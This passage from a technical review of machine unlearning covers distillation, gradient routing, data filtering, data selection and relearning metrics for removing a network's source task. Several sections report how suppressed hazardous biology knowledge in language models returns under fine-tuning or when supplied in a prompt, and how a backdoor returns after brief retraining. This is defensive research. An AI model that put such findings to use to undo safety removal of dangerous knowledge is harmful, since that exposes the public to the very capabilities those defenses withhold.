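Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse. In another test, a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The uniform-output loss, combined with a retaining loss, left 80 percent accuracy on the kept operations and 1.3 percent on the forgotten ones. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget data towards a random direction, produced a worse teacher, with 62 percent accuracy on the kept operations and 6.8 percent on the forgotten ones.

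Koh and colleagues tried distillation into a randomly initialized ResNet-18 in their main experiment. The student's percentages below are calculated from the differences listed in the supplement to *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning*.

| | Transfer-learned | Gradient collision | Distilled student | Target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 70.93 | 68.96 | 39.10 | 35.12 |
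| Relearning, 10% of CIFAR-100 | 68.10 | 43.57 | 28.84 | 27.67 |
| Relearning, 1% of house numbers | 61.97 | 55.87 | 27.26 | 31.33 |

The student lost 97 percent of the head start on CIFAR-100, far more than the gradient collision loss removed. But it kept only 4 of the 36 points that the source task had added to target accuracy. The result was nearly the same with a larger teacher, ResNet-50.

Koh and colleagues attribute the student's 39 percent to the teacher's lack of knowledge of the target task. This is hard to accept if the teacher was the transfer-learned model, which scores 70.93 percent. A shortage of images is a more likely cause. The supplement doesn't specify which images they used for distillation, but 39 percent is plausible for a student that saw only the 500 target images and so got only 5,000 numbers from its teacher, ten probabilities per image.

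Lee and colleagues' student was trained on a billion tokens of English, and for each one the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. English also made up half of the training data, which was enough to learn the language without any Korean. The retrained model therefore performs well in their experiment, unlike the one in Koh and colleagues' experiment. Distillation into a randomly initialized network works when the distillation data are rich enough to teach the wanted behavior from scratch.

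An owner could get more data by distilling on the 50,000 source images with only the target head's outputs, as Koh and colleagues' retaining loss does. The student would probably score well above 39 percent on the target task, but also relearn CIFAR-100 more easily than the student in the table. The size of that difference would measure how much source knowledge the target predictions carry by themselves.

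### Starting partway between old and random weights

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as pre-training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the suppressed model instead of replacing it, and then repair it by distillation. Their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

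where $N$ is a fresh set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to destroy and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains 6 percent of a random one. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retained task, or has gone through the pre-training data once.

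Raising $\alpha$ slowed relearning and lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation. The owner needs to label only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$.

The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues had little data for the repair. They suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology or cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They then shrank every weight by a quarter and distilled on text equal to 0.015 percent of the original training corpus. The model relearned the suppressed knowledge more slowly, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little distillation.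 With only 500 target images for the repair, the drop in performance would probably be much larger.

A company that already plans to distill its model into a smaller one can do the unlearning first and pay almost nothing extra.

### Narrow models from broad ones

Pruning makes a smaller network by deleting parts of a large one. If an owner could delete every part the target task doesn't use, the source task would disappear with them. Michaud and colleagues, who used bit-counting networks to show that some narrow skills need broad training, also compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks.

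They rank each neuron by how much the loss on the narrow task would change without it. Testing every neuron is slow in a large model, so they estimate the change from one gradient:

$$\hat s_g = \Big|\sum_{i \in g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i\Big|,$$

where $g$ is the set of weights that belong to the neuron. If a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 with slopes 0.1 and 0.03, the sum is 0.05 − 0.06, so deleting the neuron should change the loss by only about 0.01. They delete the lowest-ranked neurons and then train the rest on the narrow task to repair the damage.

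Their image task was to recognize only the even digits, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that could recognize all ten digits. To reach 97 percent accuracy at a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from random weights. Only pruning could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons. In their language test, the narrow task was to predict Python code. It took less data to prune and retrain a Llama model with 1 billion parameters than to distill a new model from one with 8 billion.

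These tests favor pruning as a way to get a small, capable model, but Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what else the pruned models could still do. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well for Python as deleting the lowest-ranked ones. The ranking had evidently not found separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, so there is little reason to think that pruning by rank removed the other skills selectively. Koh and colleagues advise against pruning for unlearning because pruning is meant to preserve what a network knows while cutting redundancy.

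### Subtracting what came last

Ilharco and colleagues proposed task-vector subtraction in 2022. It suits forgetting the task learned last, but subtracting the source task would almost certainly ruin the target task too.

An adapter keeps such a vector separate from the start. The engineer freezes the trained network and trains a small set of additional weights on the new task. Deleting those weights restores the original network exactly, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate what to subtract.

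In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested adapters for this purpose. They trained a language model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, then added one adapter for each of four specialties: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With one adapter active, the model came close to the performance of a model trained only on the general data and that specialty. With all four active, it generally did worse.

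To put the source task in an adapter, an owner would have to reverse the order of transfer learning, training the base network on the 500 target images first and then adding the source adapter. Deleting the adapter would leave a model trained only on the target images.

### Reserving part of the network for removable data

Gradient routing sets aside part of a network during training so that the owner can delete that part afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets every example pass through the network as usual but blocks some of its gradients during the backward pass, so each kind of data trains only the parts the engineer chose for it.

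Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and reconstructs the image from it. They used digits 0 to 4 to train only the top half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 to train only the bottom half. A penalty on large code values encouraged the halves to specialize. They then trained a new decoder that could read only the bottom half. It reconstructed digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

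This separation doesn't happen by itself. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one group of digits could also reconstruct the other group well. Routing has to work against the shared features that help transfer learning.

For language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train from random weights. On selected words in the forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
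3. Delete the extra neurons and fine-tune briefly on the retain data to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories with a 28-million-parameter model. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labeled only some of those stories, routing worked better than removing the labeled ones before training. They attribute this to absorption, in which unlabeled examples of a topic also tend to train the extra neurons once those neurons specialize in it. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

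#### A stricter version

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, block the gradients of the weights themselves, which stops more of the leakage into the rest of the network. In their method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), examples labeled "forget" update only the removable weights. For examples labeled "retain", SGTM sets the removable weights to zero, so the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled examples update all the weights.

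They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each block of layers, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. After deleting this part, they measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring the model's loss on biology back to that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Tokens of biology text |
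|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM slowed learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 percent, measured in compute. Part of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from this undertraining. Its advantage over a model trained without biology articles disappeared late in fine-tuning when that model was equally undertrained.

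Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage when removing Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent had leaked. Leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

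#### Several removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended routing to several removable parts and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each specialty next to the core module in every layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is a module and $m_i$ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if not. The core is always on. Specialist text always trains its own module, but trains the shared weights only with a probability $p$ that the engineer chooses. A higher $p$ makes the model better at the specialty and harder to separate from it.

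Roland and colleagues express a model's loss as the share of an ordinary training run that reaches the same loss, so 0.6 means the model is as good as the ordinary one was after 60 percent of its training. On children's stories with four removable topics, one removed topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 when the model was trained without it. Retained topics averaged 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. The removed topic's scores are well above zero because learning general English lowers the loss on any story.

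In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM also matched filtering on the four specialties. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens of a removed specialty restored little more of it than in a filtered model, but mostly reversed unlearning done with the uniform-output loss. GRAM's modules also worked together when all were on, unlike adapters. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the data, removed specialties scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters.

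From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and with both methods the removed specialty fell further behind as the models grew. Each of the two largest sizes had only one run, and GRAM's score on the retained specialty departed from the trend at 5 billion. One GRAM model replaces five filtered ones, so it needs a fifth of the training computation. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially.

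#### Why routing doesn't fit a source task

The specialist text in Roland and colleagues' main experiment was 1 percent as large as the general text. Here the source dataset is 100 times as large as the target dataset, which reverses the effect of routing. If the source images trained only a removable module, the core would learn from just the 500 target images, and deleting the module would leave roughly the target-only model.

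Letting some source images train the core would give it better features, but the owner would quickly lose control over what can be removed. Roland and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ and oversampled each specialty by a factor of three or four. By my calculation, specialist text then accounted for less than 2 percent of the core's updates. With 100 source batches for each target batch, the same setting would have source images account for 98 percent. The core would be almost an ordinary pre-trained network, so deleting the module would remove little.

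It might be better to divide the network by layer. Yosinski and colleagues found that the first layers of an image network transfer almost perfectly and later ones less well. An owner could let updates from the source task change any neuron in the early layers, but restrict them to removable neurons in the later layers. The early layers would still give a competitor some head start, and the owner would have to test whether the target task needs more than those layers provide.

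### Leaving data out of pre-training

Filtering removes unwanted data before training, so the network has nothing to forget. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model extracts keywords from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords go straight into the training data. This covers about 92 percent of them.
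3. A small classifier reads the rest and rejects those it considers hazardous.

The classifier took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and rejects every document with two or more keywords.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and found no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as defenses added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those defenses but did not teach the filtered models any hazardous biology.

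The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a passage in the prompt contained it. Circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, which worked no better than filtering. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

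Filtering out the whole source dataset gives the target-only model, so filtering is useful only when part of the source is unwanted. For example, an owner who must not release a network that recognizes certain objects could leave those classes out and pre-train on the rest. The owner must know what to exclude before training, and must pre-train again if the list changes. Filtering doesn't help a company whose entire source dataset is private.

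### Training on substitutes

Another option is to train on data that nobody will withdraw, chosen to resemble the data that someone might. *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* does this for target data. It assumes a network pre-trained on a permanent dataset and a target dataset whose owner may later forbid training on it. For each target class, the method does the following:

1. Compute the pre-trained network's features for the target images and for every image in the permanent dataset.
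2. Score each permanent image by the average inner product between its features and those of the target images in the class.
3. Take the highest-scoring permanent images and give them the target class's label, whatever their original labels were.

The network then fine-tunes on these substitutes and on any target images with permanent permission. It never trains on the other target images, so withdrawing them later requires no change to the network. Selecting the substitutes takes little compute because the score is one inner product per image and class, $z_i^\top \bar z_c$, where $z_i$ is a permanent image's features and $\bar z_c$ is the average features of target class $c$.

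The experiments used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, substitutes also taken from ImageNet, and 1,000 training images from each target dataset. For pet breeds and a collection of everyday objects, training on substitutes alone worked almost as well as training on the real target images. For flowers and one set of satellite images, it worked clearly less well. For house numbers and another set of satellite images, the substitutes didn't help. The benefit was larger when the target dataset resembled ImageNet.

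A company with a private source dataset could use its private images to select similar ones from a public collection, pre-train on those, and then fine-tune on the target. The released network would never have trained on the private images, so a competitor who fine-tuned it could gain little from those images. The target would keep whatever part of the gain the public images can provide. The size of that part depends on how similar the two collections are, and the company would have to pre-train a new network to find out.

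The private data would still influence which public images the network saw. *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* counts this as exact unlearning only under a relaxed definition that lets the withdrawn data guide the choice of training data, and it excludes privacy applications. That influence is probably harmless for a company that only wants to keep competitors from benefiting, but a regulator who has ordered the company to erase the data may not accept it.

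## Forgetting with part of the source data or none of it

Koh and colleagues' disposal goes through the source dataset 90 times, which is practical with 50,000 small images but not with hundreds of millions. Someone who downloads a pre-trained network and adapts it usually can't do this at all, because the company that collected the source data keeps it. A company with too much data could try to make the network forget using a well-chosen subset, while someone without the data has to get substitutes from the network itself.

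### Choosing which examples to remove

Most unlearning research takes the forget set as given, including the bounds that Allouah and colleagues proved for forget data from another distribution. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, ask which examples should be in it. They treat the unwanted data as samples from a distribution $p_1$ and the retained data as samples from a distribution $p_2$. Deleting some of the unwanted samples leaves an edited dataset with distribution $p$, which must satisfy

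$$D_{KL}(p_1 \| p) \ge \alpha, \qquad D_{KL}(p_2 \| p) \le \varepsilon.$$

The edited data must be at least $\alpha$ away from the unwanted distribution and at most $\varepsilon$ away from the retained one.

Suppose $p_1$ is a normal distribution with mean 0, $p_2$ is one with mean 0.5, and both have a variance of 1. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, so it learns only a mean. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. With 1,000 samples of each kind:

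1. Before any deletion, the fitted mean is 0.25, and the divergence from $p_1$ is 0.031.
2. After deleting all the unwanted samples, the mean is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.125.
3. To get half of that divergence, 0.0625, the mean has to reach about 0.354.

Random removal reaches the target after about 590 deletions. Selective removal deletes the unwanted samples farthest from the retained mean. Most of these lie far to the left, so each deletion raises the average more, and about 130 are enough. When Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo ran this experiment, random removal had to delete 65 percent of the unwanted samples and selective removal 18 percent.

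They then tried real data, retraining a model after each round of deletions. The table gives the percentage of unwanted examples they had to delete to reach the halfway point. For real data, this is the point at which the model's accuracy or recall on the unwanted examples has halved.

| Data | Random | Selective | Reduction compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions, means 0 and 0.5 | 65 | 18 | 72 |
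| Normal distributions, means 0 and 5 | 65 | 50 | 23 |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 80 | 50 | 38 |
| Text messages from a spam dataset | 90 | 75 | 17 |
| Online comments with profanity | 100 | 85 | 15 |

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* reports savings of 15 to 82 percent in its abstract, relative to deleting the whole unwanted domain. Selective removal helps most when the two distributions are close, because the unwanted samples then differ more in how much they matter.

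For cats, the best score was the distance from an image's features to the average features of the other nine classes, minus the distance to the average features of cats. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. But accuracy on cats also stayed high until about half of the cat images were removed, because a network can learn the class from the remaining half.

This redundancy is a bigger problem when the source is 100 times larger than the target. With 50,000 source samples and 500 target samples in the one-dimensional example, random removal has to delete 99.6 percent of the source to reach the halfway point, while selective removal has to delete only about 37 percent. Selective removal leaves about 32,000 source samples, chosen so that their average is near the target's. The model in the example can learn only that average, but a neural network could still learn most of the source classes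 from 32,000 images.

The two thresholds limit what a model trained on the edited data can learn. If the model minimizes its log loss on those data, its loss on the unwanted distribution exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least $\alpha - \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. On the retained distribution, the excess is at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee about the unwanted data is useful when the two domains contain similar inputs with different labels. When the source images look nothing like the target images, $\delta_1$ can account for nearly all of the divergence, leaving almost no guarantee.

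Deleting the whole unwanted domain does not give the largest possible divergence from it. For normal distributions with equal variance, the best trade-off is

$$\varepsilon = \Big(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{D_{KL}(p_1 \| p_2)}\Big)^2.$$

If the unwanted mean is 0 and the retained mean is 2, deleting every unwanted sample gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Accepting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows $\alpha = 3$, with a fitted mean of about 2.45, past the retained mean. A company that wants its network to relearn the source more slowly than the target-only model would is asking for something similar.

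### A test in place of a divergence

A KL divergence summarizes the difference between two distributions in one number. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, use a hypothesis test instead. A tester receives a sample and must decide whether it comes from the edited data or the unwanted distribution. For each false-alarm rate $a$, the trade-off function $T(p, p_1)(a)$ is the smallest share of unwanted samples that the best possible test misses. The two conditions become

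$$T(p, p_1) \le f_d, \qquad T(p, p_2) \ge f_c,$$

and they must hold at every false-alarm rate. The owner chooses the limits $f_d$ and $f_c$, for example by picking two pairs of normal distributions for comparison.

Suppose the pair for $f_d$ has means two units apart and the pair for $f_c$ has means half a unit apart, all with variance 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best test misses 36 percent of samples in the first pair and 87 percent in the second. At that rate, the edited data must therefore differ enough from the unwanted data that some test catches at least 64 percent of unwanted samples, and be similar enough to the retained data that no test catches more than 13 percent of retained samples.

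These conditions imply the KL version, here with $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.125$. They also limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Pandey and Kulkarni work out the possible trade-offs for normal distributions of any dimension and for several other families. They prove that neither random nor selective removal achieves the best trade-off possible in theory. Their definition also allows several unwanted populations with a separate limit for each, which could be useful for a source with many classes.

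### Selection for language models

Ranking examples by their distance from an average works best when each domain forms a single round cloud. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, argue that a language model's internal representations don't fit this description. Their method, MAMUSHI, trains a small classifier to tell the representations of unwanted texts from those of retained texts. With equal weight on both groups, the log-odds of an ideal classifier are

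$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}.$$

A representation that is eight times as common among unwanted texts as among retained ones scores $\log 8$, or 2.08. MAMUSHI deletes the examples with the highest scores. Mohanty and colleagues proved that, with exact scores and any fixed number of deletions, this choice gives both the largest divergence from the unwanted distribution and the smallest from the retained one.

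They tested the method on toxic comments and on newsgroup posts about unwanted topics. One test used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The goal was to raise perplexity on the unwanted posts halfway to the level of a model trained only on the retained posts. The table shows the percentage of unwanted posts each selection method needed to reach that goal. The core-set method picks the most typical posts.

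| Training after selection | Random | Core-set | MAMUSHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a fresh base model | 62 | 64 | 24 |
| NegGrad+, ascent with a retaining loss | 61 | 26 | 21 |
| SalUn | 40 | 35 | 36 |

With a fresh model, MAMUSHI needed 61 percent fewer examples than random selection, but with SalUn it needed only about 10 percent fewer. Mohanty and colleagues think SalUn can remove a topic using almost any sample of it. For each result, they checked that perplexity on the retained posts was at most 5.6 times that of the model trained on all the posts. That limit is far too loose for an owner who wants to lose no more than two points of target accuracy.

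MAMUSHI also assumes that the retained data greatly outnumber the unwanted data. The proof that its ranking is optimal doesn't need this assumption, but a real classifier makes errors, and the bound on their harm to the retained distribution is proportional to the ratio of unwanted to retained data. At 100 to 1, this factor is 900 times as large as at 1 to 9. The classifier would also have only 500 target images to learn the retained distribution from.

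### Deletion doesn't change the network

Deleting examples from a dataset does not change a network already trained on them. The owner has to retrain the network on the edited data or give the selected examples to an unlearning method. Allouah and colleagues compared these options by measuring what percentage of CIFAR-10 cat images they had to select to lower accuracy on cats to 20 percent. Retraining required 60 percent with selective removal and 80 percent with random removal. SalUn required 55 and 68 percent, and simple fine-tuning required 88 and 98 percent.

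Retraining on the edited source data means pre-training again and then fine-tuning on the target. The remaining source images would be those most like the target, so the network might keep much of its gain from pre-training. But it would still have trained on thousands of source images, so this approach would not satisfy an order to erase the dataset.

Using the selected images for disposal would save more computation. With a fifth of CIFAR-100, 90 passes would process 900,000 images instead of 4.5 million. But the retaining loss relies on source images that activate the target's features, and MAMUSHI's ranking picks the source images least like the target, which probably suit that loss poorly. An owner would do better to choose separate sets for forgetting and retaining. The experiments above don't show how either choice would affect relearning.

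### Forgetting classes without their images

Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting without access to the source data. Their setting is source-free domain adaptation, in which someone adapts a trained classifier to a new kind of image using only unlabeled target images. For example, a company might adapt a land-use classifier to another country. The target images cover only some of the source classes, and the company doesn't want the adapted classifier to retain the others, such as airports.

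Ordinary adaptation carries over source classes that are absent from the target data. Devalapally and colleagues adapted classifiers to target data that lacked three of the source classes, then tested them on target-style images of those classes. The classifiers recognized 58.1 percent of the images on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, and 90.1 percent on Office31, a dataset of office objects photographed in three settings.

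Devalapally and colleagues call the task of removing such classes during adaptation SCADA-UL. Their method for it has four steps:

1. Start from random noise and change its pixels until the source model confidently assigns it to the class to be forgotten.
2. Run this input through the current model, set the probability of the forgotten class to zero, and scale up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
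3. Update the model with the ordinary adaptation loss on target images plus cross-entropy on the generated input, using the rescaled probabilities as its label.
4. Adjust the input so that the updated model again assigns it to the forgotten class, and return to step 2.

Suppose the model gives a generated input probabilities of 0.90 for backpack, 0.06 for bottle, 0.03 for chair and 0.01 for lamp. To forget backpacks, the new label sets backpack to 0 and rescales the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This keeps the model's relative probabilities for the other classes, so learning the label disturbs them less than an arbitrary label would. On OfficeHome, the method kept 75.1 percent accuracy on the retained classes with rescaled labels, 70.5 percent with uniform labels and only 1.5 percent with random ones.

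The next table compares this method with adaptation alone and with a model retrained on the source data without the unwanted classes and then adapted. The retrained model serves only as a standard, since building it requires the source data. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones.

| Target data | Adaptation only | Retrained | Adaptation with unlearning |
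|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 75.8 / 58.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 | 75.1 / 0.0 |
| Office31 | 76.8 / 90.1 | 77.4 / 0.0 | 76.6 / 0.0 |
| DomainNet-126, objects in four styles | 67.7 / 38.7 | 66.3 / 0.0 | 65.6 / 0.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 / 16.0 | 39.6 / 0.0 | 38.1 / 0.0 |
| Land use | 76.2 / 24.3 | 76.2 / 0.0 | 75.9 / 0.0 |

On all these scores, the method comes within about 1.5 points of retraining. It took 382 seconds on OfficeHome and 691 on DomainNet-126, while retraining and adapting took 697 and 1,109. Timing also mattered. When Devalapally and colleagues applied the forgetting before adaptation, accuracy on the forgotten OfficeHome classes rose back to 52.0 percent, and applying it afterwards reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 58.2 percent.

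The loss on the retained classes can be larger with other adaptation methods. In a test on DomainNet-126 with one forgotten class, unlearning lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 67.7 to 65.2 percent with the method used in the table. Accuracy fell from 79.0 to 68.6 percent with UCon-SFDA, a stronger adaptation method, and from 68.2 to 50.9 percent with SHOT, an older one.

Zero accuracy on the forgotten classes is also limited evidence of forgetting. The retrained model scores zero because it never learned to use those labels, but a network can reach the same score by changing only its last layer. On DomainNet-126, a membership inference attack designed to distinguish forgotten classes from classes the model had never seen succeeded in 42.2 percent of cases after unlearning, compared with 64.5 percent after adaptation alone and 53.1 percent after retraining. Devalapally and colleagues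 did not measure how quickly the model could relearn the classes.

Their theoretical explanation has an error. They state that the unlearning loss produces much larger gradients for the last-layer weights of the retained classes than for those of the forgotten class. If the retained classes together have a probability of at most $\delta$, the claimed ratio is at least $1/\delta - 1$, or 9 in the backpack example. But the proof uses the same symbol for the probabilities of a retained class and the forgotten class. The gradients are proportional to the old probabilities minus the new ones, which gives 0.90 for backpack and −0.54, −0.27 and −0.09 for the retained classes. The retained classes' gradients therefore have the same total size as the forgotten class's. The theorem can't explain the measured accuracies, although they don't depend on it.

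### Why a mixed source is harder

Devalapally and colleagues tested forgetting on at most six classes, in three requests of two classes each. In the experiments on distributional unlearning, the unwanted data were a single class of images or one domain of text. None of these experiments tested forgetting a whole source task.

The samples in a source dataset with many classes may not lie near their mean. Suppose half of the source samples lie around −3 and half around 3, while the target samples lie around 0. The source and target have the same mean, so the one-dimensional model from the beginning of this section would count the source as forgotten before any deletion, even though the two datasets hardly overlap.

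MAMUSHI's classifier could handle this example, because it compares densities at each point instead of distances between averages. But a limited number of deletions would still be spread unevenly across the source classes. If the target contains cats, the highest-scoring CIFAR-100 images might be flowers and the lowest-scoring ones leopards. Deleting half of the source could then remove every flower and no leopards. Separate limits for each class, as Pandey and Kulkarni's definition allows, would prevent this but would require more deletions. Mohanty and colleagues warn that a single distribution may be too coarse for several kinds of unwanted behavior.

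Generated inputs look like noise to a person, and inside the network they resemble the forgotten class only slightly more than other classes. In one test, the cosine similarity between their features and those of real source images was 0.36 for the forgotten class and 0.33 for the retained classes. The inputs reflect what the classification head responds to, which may be a small part of what the feature extractor learned about a class. To forget 100 classes, the method would need separate inputs for each. It also divides each pass through the target data equally among the forgotten classes, so each would get 1 percent of the updates, instead of a third with three classes.

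The relabeling step fails when the whole source task must be forgotten. Devalapally and colleagues' method moves probability from forgotten classes to retained ones in the same head. In Koh and colleagues' setup, every class in the source head must be forgotten, so no retained probability is left to rescale. Training on uniform labels would still be possible, but the network could fit them by changing only the head. If the company removed the source head before releasing the network, someone who downloads it also has no class outputs from which to generate the inputs.

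Forgetting is harder when the user doesn't know which classes to forget. Devalapally and colleagues tried to identify the classes absent from the target data by adding up the model's probabilities for each class over all the target images and picking the classes with the lowest totals. When they adapted a model from sketches to paintings, this method wrongly selected cows and pencils, which the model failed to recognize in paintings. It also missed the Great Wall of China, because the model had assigned that class some probability in pictures of castles. Accuracy on the classes to be forgotten fell only from 67.6 to 29.6 percent.

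A language model can generate samples of what it learned, which makes it easier to find substitutes for a broad source dataset. Sasaki and colleagues used such samples for their forgetting loss. An image classifier can only classify images it is given. Someone without the source data could run it on public photographs and use its predictions as labels, but the photographs would reveal only the source knowledge they happen to activate.

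## How to measure whether the source task is gone

The simplest measure of forgetting is source accuracy, the share of source test images that the unlearned network still labels correctly with the source head. A forgetting loss can lower this score by damaging only the head, so Koh and colleagues judged their networks by relearning accuracy instead.

### Low source accuracy, high relearning accuracy

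The table gives three measurements, in percent, of the networks from the main experiment. Relearning used a tenth of CIFAR-100, the source dataset. The membership column averages the scores of four attacks designed to distinguish source training images from source test images. Guessing would score 50.

| Network | Source accuracy | Membership attacks | Relearning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer-learned | 67.46 | 64.84 | 68.10 |
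| Raised cross-entropy | 0.02 | 52.40 | 60.92 |
| Uniform outputs | 2.74 | 51.32 | 55.06 |
| Random labels | 1.64 | 50.80 | 53.94 |
| Gradient collision | 2.41 | 50.44 | 43.57 |
| Target-only | 1.22 | 50.59 | 27.67 |

The network unlearned by raising cross-entropy had the lowest source accuracy, 0.02 percent, but it relearned CIFAR-100 best of the four unlearned networks, so an owner who chose by source accuracy would have picked the worst one. It classified two of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images correctly, while guessing would get about 100 right. A score this far below guessing, like SOPHON's, suggests that the features still distinguish the classes.

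The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of the networks. With $d$ for the difference between a network's two ranks and $n$ for the number of networks, it is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the four unlearned networks in the table, the squared rank differences add up to 14, so the correlation between source accuracy and relearning accuracy is −0.4. *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* reports −0.505 for a larger group of networks, unlearned with the same four losses and many values of the weight $\lambda$. Part of this negative correlation comes from differences between the losses, since the gradient collision networks tended to have the highest source accuracy and to relearn least. But a useful measure of forgetting would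 have a strong positive correlation with relearning accuracy.

Other measurements of a network's outputs have the same weakness, as Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They show that all the original network's features can be copied into the hidden layer of any network and connected to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every image, but the hidden layer now contains everything the original network had learned. No score computed from outputs alone can therefore prove that the knowledge is gone.

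Their experiments show that a little training can bring hidden knowledge back. They used an image network with a backdoor, so a small pattern in an image made it output a class chosen by an attacker. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, but one to ten training steps restored it. In one test, a single step on 128 images, eight of them with the pattern, was enough, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero in a network that had never had the backdoor.

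### How much source data to relearn from

A relearning test retrains the unlearned network on some labeled source images, using a given training recipe. It shows how much a competitor with those images would gain from the network. It doesn't distinguish missing information from information that is only slow to recover, so immunized networks can do well on it.

Koh and colleagues repeated the test with between 1 and 100 percent of CIFAR-100. The order of the networks stayed the same, but the gaps between them shrank as the share approached 100 percent. With all 50,000 images, a network needs little prior knowledge of the task to learn it. The original source network started from random weights and reached 71.54 percent accuracy with those images. A test that used only the full dataset could therefore show high relearning accuracy for every network, including one that had never seen a source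 image.

A relearning score is hard to interpret without the target-only model's score on the same images. Gradient collision scored 43.57 percent, but only the 16 points above the target-only model's score can come from the source training.

By testing several amounts of data, the owner can also express the head start as a number of images. Suppose the target-only model needs 12,000 source images to match what the unlearned network reaches with 5,000. The remaining knowledge then saves a competitor 7,000 images. This unit is convenient for a company that knows what its images cost to collect, and it doesn't depend on how hard the task is.

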